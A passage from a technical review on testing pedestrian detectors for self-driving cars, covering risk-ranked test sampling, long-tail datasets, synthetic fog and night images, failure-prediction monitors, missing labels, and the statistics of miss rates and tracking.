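| Possible occlusion by a vehicle | 0.23 | Detector's boxes | 12.2% | 15.0% | 61.0% |
| Night or low light | 0.19 | Image brightness | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Small or distant pedestrian | 0.15 | Detector's boxes | 24.9% | 23.5% | 83.0% |
| Glare | 0.11 | Bright pixels and contrast | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
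| Crowd | 0.08 | Number of people detected | 2.6% | 2.0% | 12.5% |
| Blur | 0.05 | Image sharpness | 10.0% | 9.5% | 10.5% |

A frame with a small pedestrian, a crowd and possible occlusion scores 0.15 + 0.08 + 0.23 = 0.46, the highest score in the pool. Glare and blur have low weights partly because they were uncommon in these 1,000 frames. This is a poor reason for a low weight, since exposure should reflect how often the car will meet a condition on the road.

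The detector was YOLOv8n, a very small model, run with an input size of 640 pixels and a confidence threshold of 0.25. Hüger counted a frame as a critical failure if it belonged to at least one slice and the detector missed at least one pedestrian in it. Critical failures made up 34.0% of the random frames, 98.5% of the highest-risk frames, and 35.0% of a third set of 200 frames chosen with simple hand-written rules.

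### Why the failure rate rose to 98.5%

Most of the gain comes from the definition of a critical failure. Of the 1,000 frames, 634 belong to no slice, so they have a risk score of zero and can't count as critical failures even if the detector misses everyone in them. Random selection could therefore average at most about 36.6% critical failures, and it reached 34.0%, or 93% of that maximum. All 200 of the highest-risk frames belong to a slice, so their maximum was 100%.

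If an evaluator had ignored the weights and drawn 200 frames at random from the 366 that belong to a slice, roughly 93% of the sample would probably have contained critical failures. The risk ranking seems to add only about five percentage points. The hand-written rules were also a weak comparison, because they picked small pedestrians and possible occlusions no more often than chance would.

The detector's miss rates give a different picture:

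| Set of 200 frames | Pedestrians missed | Frames with a critical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 95.5% | 34.0% |
| Hand-written rules | 94.7% | 35.0% |
| Highest risk | 87.3% | 98.5% |

The detector missed nearly everyone in all three sets. One likely reason is that shrinking Zenseact's images from 3,848 pixels wide to 640 reduces a pedestrian 60 pixels tall to only 10. At a miss rate of 87.3%, a frame with two pedestrians would contain at least one miss 98% of the time if the misses were independent. Critical failures were easy to find in any slice that contained people, so a better detector would have been a harder test of the ranking.

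The miss rate is lowest in the set chosen for its risk because three of the six tags, including the two most common in the set, come from the output of the detector under test. The detector has to find at least one person before the software can tag a small pedestrian, a possible occlusion or a crowd, so the ranking favours frames in which the detector partly works. If the only person in a bright, sharp frame is a child half hidden by a van, and the detector misses the child, the frame gets a risk score of zero and the evaluator never examines it.

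Hüger acknowledges that the tags may share the detector's errors, and warns against reading the lower miss rate as a sign of robustness. The number of missed people is a fairer measure of the ranking. In the 166 highest-risk frames tagged for small pedestrians, the detector missed 1,912 people, or 11.5 per frame, compared with 9.0 per frame in the frames chosen by hand-written rules. Finding nearly 30% more misses for the same effort is useful, but far less than a threefold gain.

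Adding up the weights also excludes rare conditions. None of the pool's three frames with glare made the top 200, because frames with a more heavily weighted problem or several common ones ranked higher. The hand-written rules picked all three. Hüger suggests reserving places for each slice and keeping a random sample as a control. Under RISC, evaluators must also state which slices had too few frames to support a conclusion. In this test, those included night and glare. This requirement may be the most valuable part of the protocol, because it applies however the frames were chosen.

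An evaluator could avoid the main problem by tagging frames with lidar, human labels or a different detector, and by counting every missed pedestrian, inside or outside the slices. Sampling some frames from outside the slices would also let the evaluator estimate an overall rate. If 95% of the frames in a slice and 40% of the others contained a miss, the rate for Hüger's pool would be 0.366 × 95% + 0.634 × 40%, or about 60%.

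### Datasets of rare objects and events

To build *CODA*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) used software that grouped lidar points into objects, removed background such as buildings and trees, and then removed anything a trained detector had recognised. On ONCE, a dataset of a million scenes, this left about 10% of the scenes for people to check, and they kept 1,057. With additions from KITTI and nuScenes, CODA has 1,500 scenes and 5,937 labelled objects in 34 classes, including traffic cones, dogs and strollers. Every object blocks, or is about to block, a path the car could take.

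The best detector on CODA was a RetinaNet trained on BDD100K. Its average recall, taken over the ten COCO overlap (IoU) thresholds, was 12.8%, compared with 40.4% on BDD100K's own validation images. But more than 90% of CODA's objects belong to classes outside the common ones, and many of those classes have no labels in BDD100K, so the model would have been trained to treat them as background. On CODA's unusual pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles, its average recall was 27.5%, and its recall at an IoU threshold of 0.5 was 58.1%. These results are more relevant to pedestrian safety, although they combine all three groups. They suggest that a detector can miss unusual-looking objects even when it was trained on their class.

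Average recall also doesn't penalize false alarms. Among models trained on another dataset, RetinaNet scored 11.9% and Cascade R-CNN 8.3%, but RetinaNet output about 86 boxes per image and Cascade R-CNN about 21. When Li and colleagues allowed each model only ten boxes per image, the scores were almost equal. CODA is also a poor test for distant pedestrians, because the lidar search discarded very small or faraway objects.

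Waymo's long-tail dataset covers events instead of objects. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents 4,021 segments of 20 seconds, sorted into 11 categories such as construction, cyclists and debris. The pedestrian category includes people who cross while hidden or in bad weather, or who behave unexpectedly. To show how rare these events are, Xu and colleagues searched 6.4 million miles of driving logs. Automatic rules selected 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, and human reviewers kept 30% of those, leaving 0.03% of the total. The rules rely heavily on Waymo's own detections and tracks, so they may miss events in which the software never detected the pedestrian.

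The dataset's metric scores the path a driving model plans. Experts rated three possible paths for each event from 0 to 10, and a model receives the rating of a path it stays close to. The score drops as the model's path moves away from the rated one, but never below 4, even if the model's path would hit someone. Of the six models that Xu and colleagues describe in detail, Poutine scored highest at 7.99, and the others scored between 7.54 and 7.78. Before using these recordings to measure missed pedestrians, an evaluator would have to draw boxes around the pedestrians.

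Two collections have similar limits for this purpose. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) presents 1,000 nine-second scenarios with road closures, accidents, bad weather and other unusual events, 88% of them recorded by day. Manalu (2026), in *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving*, asked 25 video language models about 1,709 driving videos in 88 categories. All the models performed well below the level needed for safety-critical driving, often missing dangerous events or describing road users who weren't there. They answered in words, so the results are not miss rates for a detector.

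### Adding fog, darkness and pedestrians to images

Real recordings make it hard to isolate the effect of a condition. BDD100K's day-night experiment, for example, compared different streets as well as different light. *FogDrive* (2026) describes the same problem with fog, where light and traffic also change, researchers can't choose the density, and there is usually no clear-weather image of the same scene. Real test sets are also small. Foggy Driving has only 101 images, according to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026).

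FogDrive instead uses the CARLA simulator to produce scenes at graded fog densities. In its experiments, training a detector directly on foggy images worked better than first removing the fog with software. Two standard measures of image quality also did not predict how well a detector would perform on the cleaned images, so an image that looks clearer to people may be no easier for a detector.

*SparseWAM* (2026) describes using an image-editing model to add a pedestrian to real driving photographs, remove the vehicle ahead, or turn the scene to night or rain, with 400 pairs of images for each change. Because the street and camera angle stay the same, a difference in a driving model's output should come from the edit. But the editing model can also move other road users or leave visible flaws, so two people inspected every image. The instruction for the pedestrian edits was to add someone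 walking on the road in front of the camera, so these images don't test harder cases, such as a child behind a parked van.

The best evidence on whether synthetic conditions predict real ones comes from Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They took models trained on Cityscapes and compared their scores on artificially altered images with their scores on ACDC, a set of real driving images in bad conditions:

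| Synthetic change | Real condition | Correlation between scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 changes | ACDC as a whole | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic changes are a reliable substitute for real conditions overall, though they note weak results for fog and night. That conclusion seems too strong for safety testing. Models that are better in general tend to do better on both synthetic and real images, which could account for much of the 0.759 correlation. The correlation could also be high even if every model did far worse in real fog than in synthetic fog, because it shows only whether the models' scores rise and fall together.

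The poor result for night doesn't rule out simulating darkness, because the standard brightness change makes images lighter. A better simulation might work well. The study also tested segmentation models, which classify every pixel instead of drawing boxes, so the same correlations may not hold for missed pedestrians.

Training experiments give another reason to be cautious about synthetic fog. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) reports that detectors trained only on synthetic fog did slightly worse on real fog than a detector trained on clear images. If synthetic fog closely resembled real fog, training on it should have helped.

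Simulation can also miss failures that occur on real hardware. In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026), simulation predicted about 67% of the image changes that made a physical robot fail. Another 28 changes looked harmless in simulation but sent the robot out of bounds. The test used a robot rather than a car, but differences in cameras, lighting and friction affect both. A failure on a synthetic image is a good reason to look for the same failure in real recordings or on a test track, but a pass is much weaker evidence of how the detector will perform.

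### Predicting misses while driving

A car could also run a monitor, a second model that warns when the detector is likely to have missed someone. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) presents a monitor called KGFP, which compares the detector's internal features with a description of the image from DINO, a general-purpose vision model. KGFP converts each into a list of 64 numbers and measures the angle between the two lists. Training makes the angle small for images in which the detector found every person and large for images in which it missed at least one.

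Zimmermann and colleagues tested KGFP with a YOLOv8 detector on COCO photographs. They set the warning threshold so that about 5% of images without a missed person would trigger a false warning. The detector found 64.3% of the people across all images and 84.5% in the images that KGFP accepted. On photographs of rain, snow and fog, the figure rose only from 66.1% to 71.4%. They set the threshold on ordinary photographs, so the rate of false warnings in bad weather may differ from 5%.

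The figure rises because KGFP rejects images that probably contain a miss, so the people in those images no longer count. It doesn't find the people the detector missed. A car can't ignore the road ahead, so when KGFP rejects an image, the car would have to slow down or rely on another sensor. At 30 frames a second, a 5% false-warning rate would mean an average of 1.5 false warnings a second on an empty road. The paper's conclusion also gives 85% for unfamiliar kinds of image, but its results average only 34.2% across six such kinds, including cartoons and tattoos.

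*LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) and *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) also tested monitors on driving data. The *LFA* monitor used several layers of a camera detector's internal features, while the *TRIM* monitor used features from a lidar detector over several frames. The table gives each monitor's AUROC, the probability that it rates a random frame with a miss as riskier than a random frame without one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

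| Monitor | Test data | What counts as a failure | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGFP | COCO photographs | Any missed person | 0.93 |
| LFA with DETR | BDD100K | Any missed vehicle or person | 0.80 |
| LFA with Faster R-CNN | BDD100K | Any missed vehicle or person | 0.72 |
| TRIM | nuScenes lidar | Any missed road user in a corridor ahead | 0.70 |

On BDD100K, LFA flagged all but 3.1% of the frames in which Faster R-CNN missed something. Its published F1 score implies that about 69% of its warnings were correct. But a daytime city image in BDD100K has about 12 vehicles, so most such frames may contain a miss, and a monitor that warned constantly might do almost as well. Missing a distant parked car also counts the same as missing a pedestrian.

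The failures TRIM counts are more relevant to safety because they cover only road users within 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side. The detector missed at least one of these road users in 918 of 6,019 frames (15%). When TRIM caught 95% of those frames, it also raised false warnings on 75.9% of the others. Only about 18% of its warnings were then correct, little better than the 15% expected from warning on every frame. When it caught half of the failures, it still raised false warnings on 23.9% of the good frames.

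A simpler monitor that used only the detector's confidence scores did worse than guessing. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that frames in which the detector misses an object tend to contain more objects, and so are more likely to include one that it detects with high confidence. High confidence in the pedestrians it detects is therefore no evidence that it has found them all.

### Estimating how the detector is performing

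The same confidence threshold can give a different miss rate at night than by day, so a car might need to change its threshold as conditions change. A November 2026 study by Becker and colleagues describes a monitor that takes the detector's internal features for one unlabelled image and estimates how recall, precision and false alarms vary with the threshold in conditions like those in the image. The monitor doesn't predict whether the detector has missed someone in that particular image.

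On BDD100K, they grouped images into city, highway and residential scenes by day and night, and tested a small YOLOv10 detector. Only three of the six groups had at least 500 people in the validation split, which they required for a reliable comparison. The table shows how far each method's estimates were from the measured results for people, with lower numbers being better:

| Method | Average error, three groups | Error for city streets at night |
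|---|---|---|
| One average estimate for all conditions | 0.0587 | 0.0213 |
| Estimate from image brightness alone | 0.0409 | 0.0394 |
| Becker and colleagues' monitor | 0.0362 | 0.0365 |
| Lookup trained with scene and time labels | 0.0304 | 0.0225 |

The monitor beat the average estimate overall but did worse than the average at night, when the average happened to be close to the truth. For 46% of the nighttime city images, the monitor's estimate most resembled the one for daytime highways. Using the monitor to adjust the threshold raised the F1 score for people by only 0.006. In an earlier test on artificially degraded COCO images, the gain was 0.020, but false alarms per image more than doubled, from 0.148 to 0.327.

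The study is more useful for deciding what to test. For vehicles, night changed the detector's behaviour far more than daytime rain or snow, whose effects were barely distinguishable from random variation. An evaluator with a limited budget would do better to collect more images of night than of daytime drizzle. The finding might not hold for pedestrians. It also might not hold for heavy rain, because BDD100K's weather tags don't record intensity. There were too few images of fog to draw any conclusion about it.

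### Conditions nobody thought of

RISC can only rank the conditions on its list. A language model can lengthen the list, but it tends to suggest failures that people have already written about. None of Hüger's six slices describes a person lying against a stopped car, like the woman the Cruise robotaxi dragged. The blur tag might have been triggered, by chance, by smoke thick enough to hide firefighters.

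The other methods have a similar weakness. A search of driving logs finds only what its rules describe, and an edited image shows only the conditions somebody asked for. Monitors don't need a list of conditions, but they learn from failures in their training data. Becker and colleagues found that their monitor was least reliable in conditions unlike those it was trained on.

Developers can still look for cases they didn't anticipate. They can search for objects that lidar detects and the camera detector misses, as CODA's software did, and have people review a random sample of ordinary driving alongside the risky frames. Neither method is guaranteed to find these cases. A random sample will usually contain none of the rarest events, and if the annotators overlook the same pedestrian as the detector, the test won't count a miss.

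## Checking the labels and the number of examples

The reliability of a miss rate depends on the accuracy of the labels and the number of people in the test. Human annotators and labelling software both overlook some pedestrians, and when a detector finds these pedestrians, the detections count as false alarms. Even with perfect labels, a detector that finds all 50 children in a test could miss one child in 20 on the road.

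### When a tenth of the small pedestrians have no label

Suppose a test set shows 1,000 small pedestrians and the annotators labelled 900 of them. Two detectors each find 540 of the labelled pedestrians and raise 60 genuine false alarms, but detector B finds far more of the 100 people the annotators overlooked:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled people found | 540 of 900 | 540 of 900 |
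| Unlabelled people found | 20 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Measured miss rate | 40% | 40% |
| True miss rate | 44% | 38% |
| Measured precision | 87.1% | 79.4% |
| True precision | 90.3% | 91.2% |

B is better on both true measures, but the published results would show equal miss rates and a lower precision for B. A would probably have the better log-average miss rate too, because that measure compares detectors at the same number of false alarms per image, and B would need a higher confidence threshold to stay within that number.

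An evaluator can calculate how far off the miss rate might be. If a share *u* of the people have no label and the measured miss rate is *m*, the true miss rate lies between these limits:

(1 − *u*)*m* and (1 − *u*)*m* + *u*

The true miss rate is at the lower limit if the detector found everyone without a label, and at the upper limit if it found none of them. In the example, the limits are 36% and 46%. For a measured miss rate of 1%, they would be 0.9% and 10.9%, so missing labels most weaken claims that a detector almost never misses anyone. The true rate is probably nearer the upper limit, because annotators tend to overlook people who are small or partly hidden, and these people are also hard to detect.

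### How many people annotators overlook

Professional labelling companies also leave objects unlabelled. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) describes software that looks for these missing labels in lidar recordings. It learns from existing labels which sizes and speeds are normal for each class. Then it links a detector's boxes into tracks, discards any track that overlaps a human label, and ranks the rest by how plausible their sizes and speeds are. If an unlabelled track keeps the size of a truck and moves like one for several frames, it goes near the top of the list for a person to check.

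The researchers exhaustively searched one 15-second scene from their own dataset and found 24 objects that annotators had never labelled. The software had ranked 18 of them among its top ten suggestions for each class. In a public dataset from the ride-hailing company Lyft, they found errors in 32 of 46 scenes. A motorcycle missing from their own labels had appeared close to the car, between other vehicles, for less than a second, and an internal audit also missed it. These results don't separate pedestrians from vehicles, and the software can't find anyone its detector overlooks.

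Schubert, Kahl and colleagues (2023) checked BDD100K for label errors in *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection*. They ranked disagreements between a detector and the labels by the size of the loss, and reviewed the top 200 from a set of clear daytime images. Of the 34 errors they found, 26 were wrong classes and only two were missing boxes.

BDD100K may still have many unlabelled pedestrians. The same ranking turned up only one missing box in COCO and none in Pascal VOC, both sets of everyday photographs. When Schubert and colleagues looked only at detections that overlapped no label, they found 125 missing boxes in COCO and 175 in Pascal VOC. They did not report this second search for BDD100K, and they left out its night and bad-weather images, where people are harder to see.

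The most detailed check of pedestrian labels covers KITTI. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, had several annotators search 1,497 images for every visible person. For each box, 11 annotators then judged whether it contained a real human and 11 judged what the person was doing, which gave a probability that the box contained a pedestrian. The original annotators had labelled 896 pedestrians. The number they overlooked depends heavily on who counts:

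| People counted | Overlooked, probability at least 0.5 | Overlooked, probability at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Any size, whole image | 683 | 272 |
| At least 25 pixels tall, outside ignore regions | 228 | 97 |
| At least 40 pixels tall, outside ignore regions | 91 | 42 |

The annotators overlooked one pedestrian for every four they labelled, according to the looser count in the middle row. Another 156 pedestrians had badly fitting boxes. Even by the strictest count, the annotators overlooked one pedestrian for every 21 they labelled.

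*From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) reports a very different result from a manual check of 97 KITTI images. The corrections raised the number of boxes from 566 to 955, but 425 of the 430 new boxes were for cars, so at most five were for pedestrians. The share of missing pedestrians in one audit is therefore a poor guide to another set of images, even from the same dataset.

### What happens to scores when the labels change

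Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabelled parts of four datasets. The original labels for the 500 Cityscapes validation images left out 11.1% of 11,594 visible objects, and the new labels still left out 3.8%. The number of labelled pedestrians rose by 4.1%, from 3,419 to 3,559, and the number of labelled bicycles rose by 59%. The new labels also leave out doubtful objects, so the net rise in pedestrians doesn't show how many the original annotators overlooked.

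The researchers then scored the same detectors against both sets of labels. The table gives AP over all classes and the ten COCO overlap thresholds:

| Detector | KITTI, original | KITTI, new | Cityscapes, original | Cityscapes, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR-L | 78.5 | 27.3 | 38.2 | 42.5 |
| YOLOv8-L | 74.7 | 26.7 | 38.1 | 44.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 65.3 | 26.7 | 35.9 | 41.0 |
| Grounding DINO | 29.2 | 39.4 | 34.2 | 43.8 |

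The first three detectors had trained on each dataset's original labels, but Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a text description, had not. With the new labels, it moved from last to first of the four on KITTI and from last to second on Cityscapes. Penquitt and colleagues conclude that rankings stay largely stable, which fits their COCO results better than their KITTI and Cityscapes results. Part of the change on KITTI comes from new labelling rules rather than corrected mistakes, because the new labels include objects in regions that the original annotators had deliberately left unlabelled.

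Label errors seem to do less harm in training than in testing. When Schubert and colleagues deliberately introduced label errors equal in number to a fifth of the labels in their BDD100K training images, AP50 fell by only 1.8 points for one detector and 3.9 for another. A developer who can check only some labels should start with the test set.

### When annotators follow different rules

Two careful annotators can draw different boxes around the same person. Suppose a parked car hides the lower 55% of a pedestrian. One annotator draws a box around the visible part, and another estimates the whole body. If the boxes are equally wide, their IoU is 0.45, which is below the usual matching threshold of 0.5. A detector trained on one kind of box and scored against the other would then get both a miss and a false alarm for this pedestrian. An evaluator can avoid this by scoring visible-part and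 whole-body detection separately with CityPersons, which labels both boxes.

*The inconvenient truth of ground truth errors in automotive datasets and DNN-based detection* (Chan, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests how much such rules matter by comparing three new versions of the vehicle labels in 1,449 KITTI frames. The first included only the visible parts of vehicles and required boxes at least 15 pixels wide and tall. The second included every vehicle the annotator could identify. The third only removed original boxes that surrounded no visible vehicle. Improving the labels raised AP50 by up to 9%, but the effect depended on the detector. Removing the empty boxes from the training images helped Faster R-CNN and YOLOv5 but not DETR.

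Boxes drawn where no road user is visible can also inflate a miss rate. Schubert and colleagues found 75 false boxes among their top 200 suggestions for KITTI. In some sequences, annotators kept labelling a road user after an object such as a bus had completely hidden them. A camera detector that correctly outputs nothing there gets a miss in each of those frames.

Attributes such as age and skin tone are harder to label than whether a pedestrian is present. Wilson and colleagues left small figures out of their study because annotators disagreed about tiny crops. Keeping doubtful labels would have mixed the groups, which can hide part of the difference between them. Suppose 3% of people are children, a detector misses 44% of children and 24% of adults, and annotators label every child correctly but mistake 1% of adults for children. Almost a quarter of the people labeled as children would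 then be adults. The measured miss rate for children would be 39%, and the gap between children and adults would shrink from 20 percentage points to 15.

### Correcting a test set

The quickest way to find unlabelled people is to check a detector's most confident false alarms. Penquitt and colleagues (2026) found that ranking false alarms by confidence beat three specialised methods. On Cityscapes, the ranking found 44% of the label errors at its best setting, and 28% of its suggestions were real errors.

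Correcting labels this way can also favour the detector that made the suggestions, because the corrections add people it found but not people that only other detectors found. An evaluator should pool the false alarms of several detectors and hide from reviewers which detector raised each one. Annotators should also search a random sample of images from scratch to estimate how many people are still missing from the labels.

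In the 2025 KITTI audit, Penquitt and colleagues found that low-quality corrections introduced more errors than they removed. Their most careful procedure took about 125 seconds of annotators' time per box, not counting the time spent drawing boxes. At that rate, checking the roughly 12,000 pedestrians in BDD100K's validation split would take over 400 hours, which is feasible for a company but a lot for a university group.

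### How precise a miss rate is

Once the labels are reliable, the next question is how far the result could differ on another sample of people. If a detector misses a share *m* of *n* independent people, an approximate 95% confidence interval for its true miss rate is:

*m* ± 1.96 × √[*m*(1 − *m*) ÷ *n*]

Li and colleagues' data include about 591 children, and detectors missed 44% of them on average. For a single detector with that miss rate, the 95% confidence interval is 4 points either way, or 7 points for the roughly 190 children in their BDD100K images. Using eight detectors doesn't narrow these intervals much, because all eight were tested on the same children.

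The formula is unreliable when misses are very rare. Of the 44 detectors that Feifel and colleagues tested, seven each missed one of the 348 pedestrians close to the car. For one miss in 348, the formula gives a range from −0.3% to 0.9%, but a miss rate can't be negative. The Wilson interval is more accurate for small counts and gives a range from 0.05% to 1.6%.

A simpler method works for the 37 detectors that missed nobody. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of no misses among *n* independent people is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3 ÷ *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. With no misses among 348 people, the true miss rate is below about 0.9% with 95% confidence. With one miss, the bound is about 4.7 ÷ *n*, or 1.4%. The test therefore gives little reason to prefer a detector that missed nobody over one that missed a single person.

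Feifel and colleagues also publish confidence intervals for their log-average miss rates, which show how much the average might vary with further training runs. One design scored 4.5% on the nearby pedestrians, with an interval from 4.2% to 4.9%. Every run was tested on the same 348 people, so the interval doesn't include uncertainty from the choice of people. For an ordinary miss rate of 4.5%, that choice alone would add an uncertainty of about 2.2 points either way.

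Comparing two detectors on the same people takes fewer examples than these intervals suggest. Suppose A misses 150 of 500 pedestrians and B misses 130. If each detector was tested on a different 500 people, the difference isn't significant (z = 1.4). But if both were tested on the same 500, and A missed 40 people whom B found while B missed 20 whom A found, the comparison depends only on those 60 people. Then z = (40 − 20) ÷ √60 = 2.6, which is significant. Researchers can do this calculation only if they record which pedestrians each detector missed, not just its score.

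### Wilson's estimate for a 5-point gap

Wilson and colleagues used a more cautious bound to judge their own comparison of skin tones. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, they write, the results of *k* models on *n* examples should fall within this distance of the true values:

±√[ln(*k* ÷ δ) ÷ *n*]

For one model and δ = 0.05, the margin is 17 points for the 100 darker-skinned people in the paper's validation data and about 9 points for the 387 lighter-skinned people. The two margins add up to about 26 points, far more than the gaps of 4 to 10 points that the paper reports across a range of training settings.

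To confirm a true gap of 5 points, they calculate they would need about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people. The margins would then be 1.6 and 2.7 points, or 4.3 in total, so the measured gap would still have the correct sign. For eight models at once, the margins would total 5.6 points, so these 16,000 people would not be quite enough.

These numbers are too pessimistic for a miss rate, because the bound has to hold for any loss between 0 and 1, while the variance of a miss rate follows from the rate itself. If detectors miss about 30% of people, an ordinary significance test would have an 80% chance of finding a 5-point gap with roughly 2,600 people in one group and 880 in the other. That is still far more people than Wilson and colleagues had in their validation data.

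The bound is only a rough guide for AP, because it applies to averages in which each example contributes separately, while AP depends on how all the boxes rank by confidence. Suppose a detector finds all 100 people in a test and raises ten false alarms. AP is 100 if the false alarms have the lowest confidence and 90.9 if they have the highest, although the detector finds the same people and makes the same number of errors in both cases.

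The bootstrap is more suitable for AP. The evaluator draws images at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until the new set is as large as the original, and recalculates AP. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results give an approximate interval. For video, the evaluator should draw whole clips or rides instead of single images.

### Why 300 frames may count as one example

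Frames from one encounter are not independent trials, because they show the same person in the same clothes and lighting. At 30 frames a second, a ten-second encounter with one pedestrian produces 300 frames. If the detector finds the pedestrian in all of them, the rule of three would put its miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence, but only if the frames were independent. For estimating how often the detector misses a pedestrian throughout an encounter, the 300 frames count as one success in one trial, which only shows with the same confidence that the rate is below 95%.

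Most video falls between these extremes, because a pedestrian's size and surroundings change as the car approaches. If each person appears in *c* frames and ρ is the correlation between results for the same person, a common approximation is:

effective number of examples = total boxes ÷ [1 + (*c* − 1)ρ]

BDD100K's tracking labels contain about 440,000 boxes around 24,000 pedestrians, or about 18 boxes per pedestrian. If the correlation ρ between detection results for the same pedestrian were 0.8, these boxes would provide as much information as about 30,000 independent examples. An evaluator who treated all 440,000 as independent would get a confidence interval almost four times too narrow.

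Label errors repeat across frames too. In all but one case, the missing labels that Kang and colleagues found were for objects that annotators had overlooked throughout. In the exception, annotators had labelled the object but skipped it in a single frame. Adding more frames of the same encounter won't average out an error that repeats in every frame.

The natural unit for a safety claim is an encounter with a pedestrian. The evaluator must first define a missed encounter, for example as one in which the detector hasn't found the pedestrian by the time the car must start braking. By the rule of three, the evaluator then needs 300,000 independent encounters without a miss to support a claim of fewer than one miss in 100,000. That is more than 12 times the number of pedestrians in BDD100K's tracking labels. With one miss, the evaluator needs about 470,000 encounters.

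A detector that only just meets the claim, with a true miss rate of one in 100,000 encounters, would have a 5% chance of passing this test, which requires 300,000 encounters without a miss. A detector with a true miss rate of one in a million would have a 74% chance. The labels would also have to be extremely accurate. If one encounter in 1,000 had a label for a pedestrian who wasn't visible, the test would record about 300 false misses, and people would have to review each one.

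### Too many slices and a reused test set

An evaluator who compares 20 slices at the 5% level has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference even if none exists, assuming the comparisons are independent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. With 20 slices, each difference needs a z of about 3.0 instead of 1.96. To claim that the miss rate is low in all 20 slices at once, the same correction raises the rule-of-three bound for a slice without misses from 3 ÷ *n* to about 6 ÷ *n*.

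Chance is very unlikely to explain the age gap that Li and colleagues found, because the gap was significant in 30 of 32 comparisons and chance alone would produce one or two significant results. A single surprising result, such as a higher miss rate for cyclists in light rain, deserves more suspicion. An evaluator can look for such patterns in half of the data and test them on the other half.

Choosing between versions of a detector creates a similar problem. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions, each with a true miss rate of 30%, on 500 small pedestrians. If the versions' errors were independent, the best one would miss about 26% of the pedestrians on average, just by luck. In practice the versions would share many errors, so the advantage would be smaller, but it would still disappear on new images.

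Feifel and colleagues chose the best version from each training run using the same CityPersons validation images on which they reported results. They also suggest setting the confidence threshold as high as possible without missing any of the 348 nearby pedestrians. At that threshold, the detector can be expected to miss about one in 349 new people, even on the same kinds of streets. The 0.9% bound accounts for this choice of threshold, but not for choosing among versions. If someone picks a detector from all 44 after seeing the results, a Bonferroni correction raises the bound to about 1.9%.

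BDD100K's test labels aren't public, which makes it hard to avoid choosing and testing a detector on the same images. Researchers can split the validation images into two parts, keeping all images from a ride together. They can use one part to choose the model and its threshold, then test the detector once on the other. If they change the detector because of that score, they need new images for the next test.

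## What a detection score says about the safety of a vehicle

A detector's miss rate measures errors in single images. A miss leads to an injury only if the detector keeps missing the person for so long that the tracker never forms a usable track, the other sensors also fail, and the planner keeps the car heading towards the person. A car can therefore be fairly safe even if its detector has a high miss rate, and it can be dangerous despite an excellent detector if its planner doesn't account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, as Uber's didn't in Tempe.

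### How tracking rescues a missed frame

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing her in five frames in a row would be 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. At 30 frames per second, five frames take a sixth of a second. A car at 50 km/h travels 2.3 metres in that time, so waiting for five frames adds little to the distance it covers before reacting.

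But misses within one encounter are correlated, because darkness or a parked car can affect every frame. In the extreme case, the detector misses 10% of pedestrians in every frame and never misses the other 90%. Its miss rate per frame is still 10%, but 10% of people now go unseen throughout. The beta-binomial, a common statistical model for repeated trials, gives these results for the cases in between:

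| Correlation between frames | Unseen in all 5 frames | Unseen in all 30 frames (one second) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.001% | Practically never |
| 0.1 | 0.06% | About 1 in 70 million |
| 0.5 | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| 1 (same result every time) | 10% | 10% |

Watching for a full second leaves almost no pedestrians unseen if the correlation is 0.1, but still leaves one in 200 unseen if it is 0.5. The miss rate per frame is the same in every row, so an evaluator can't use it to tell which row applies.

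Trackers also usually need more than one detection before they treat an object as real, because many false alarms last only a frame. If a tracker requires three detections in five frames, and the detector has an independent 10% chance of missing a pedestrian in each frame, the tracker fails to confirm 0.86% of pedestrians in that time, or about 1 in 117. That is far more than the 1 in 100,000 that the detector misses in all five frames, though the tracker would confirm most of them a few frames later.

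Once a tracker has started following a person, it can predict their position through several missed frames. It can therefore follow someone who passes behind a lamp post, but it can't help with a person the detector hasn't found yet. The delay between a person becoming visible and the tracker confirming them is a more useful measure than the miss rate per frame. Researchers can measure this delay roughly, to the nearest fifth of a second, with BDD100K's tracking clips.

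### Adding lidar and radar

A second sensor helps most when it fails for different reasons than the first. Darkness impairs a camera but hardly affects lidar, which supplies its own light, while a parked van blocks both. If a camera and a lidar each missed 10% of pedestrians independently, both would miss only 1%. If instead vans hid 4% of pedestrians from both sensors, and each sensor independently missed 6.25% of the rest, each would still miss 10% overall, but both would miss about 4.4%.

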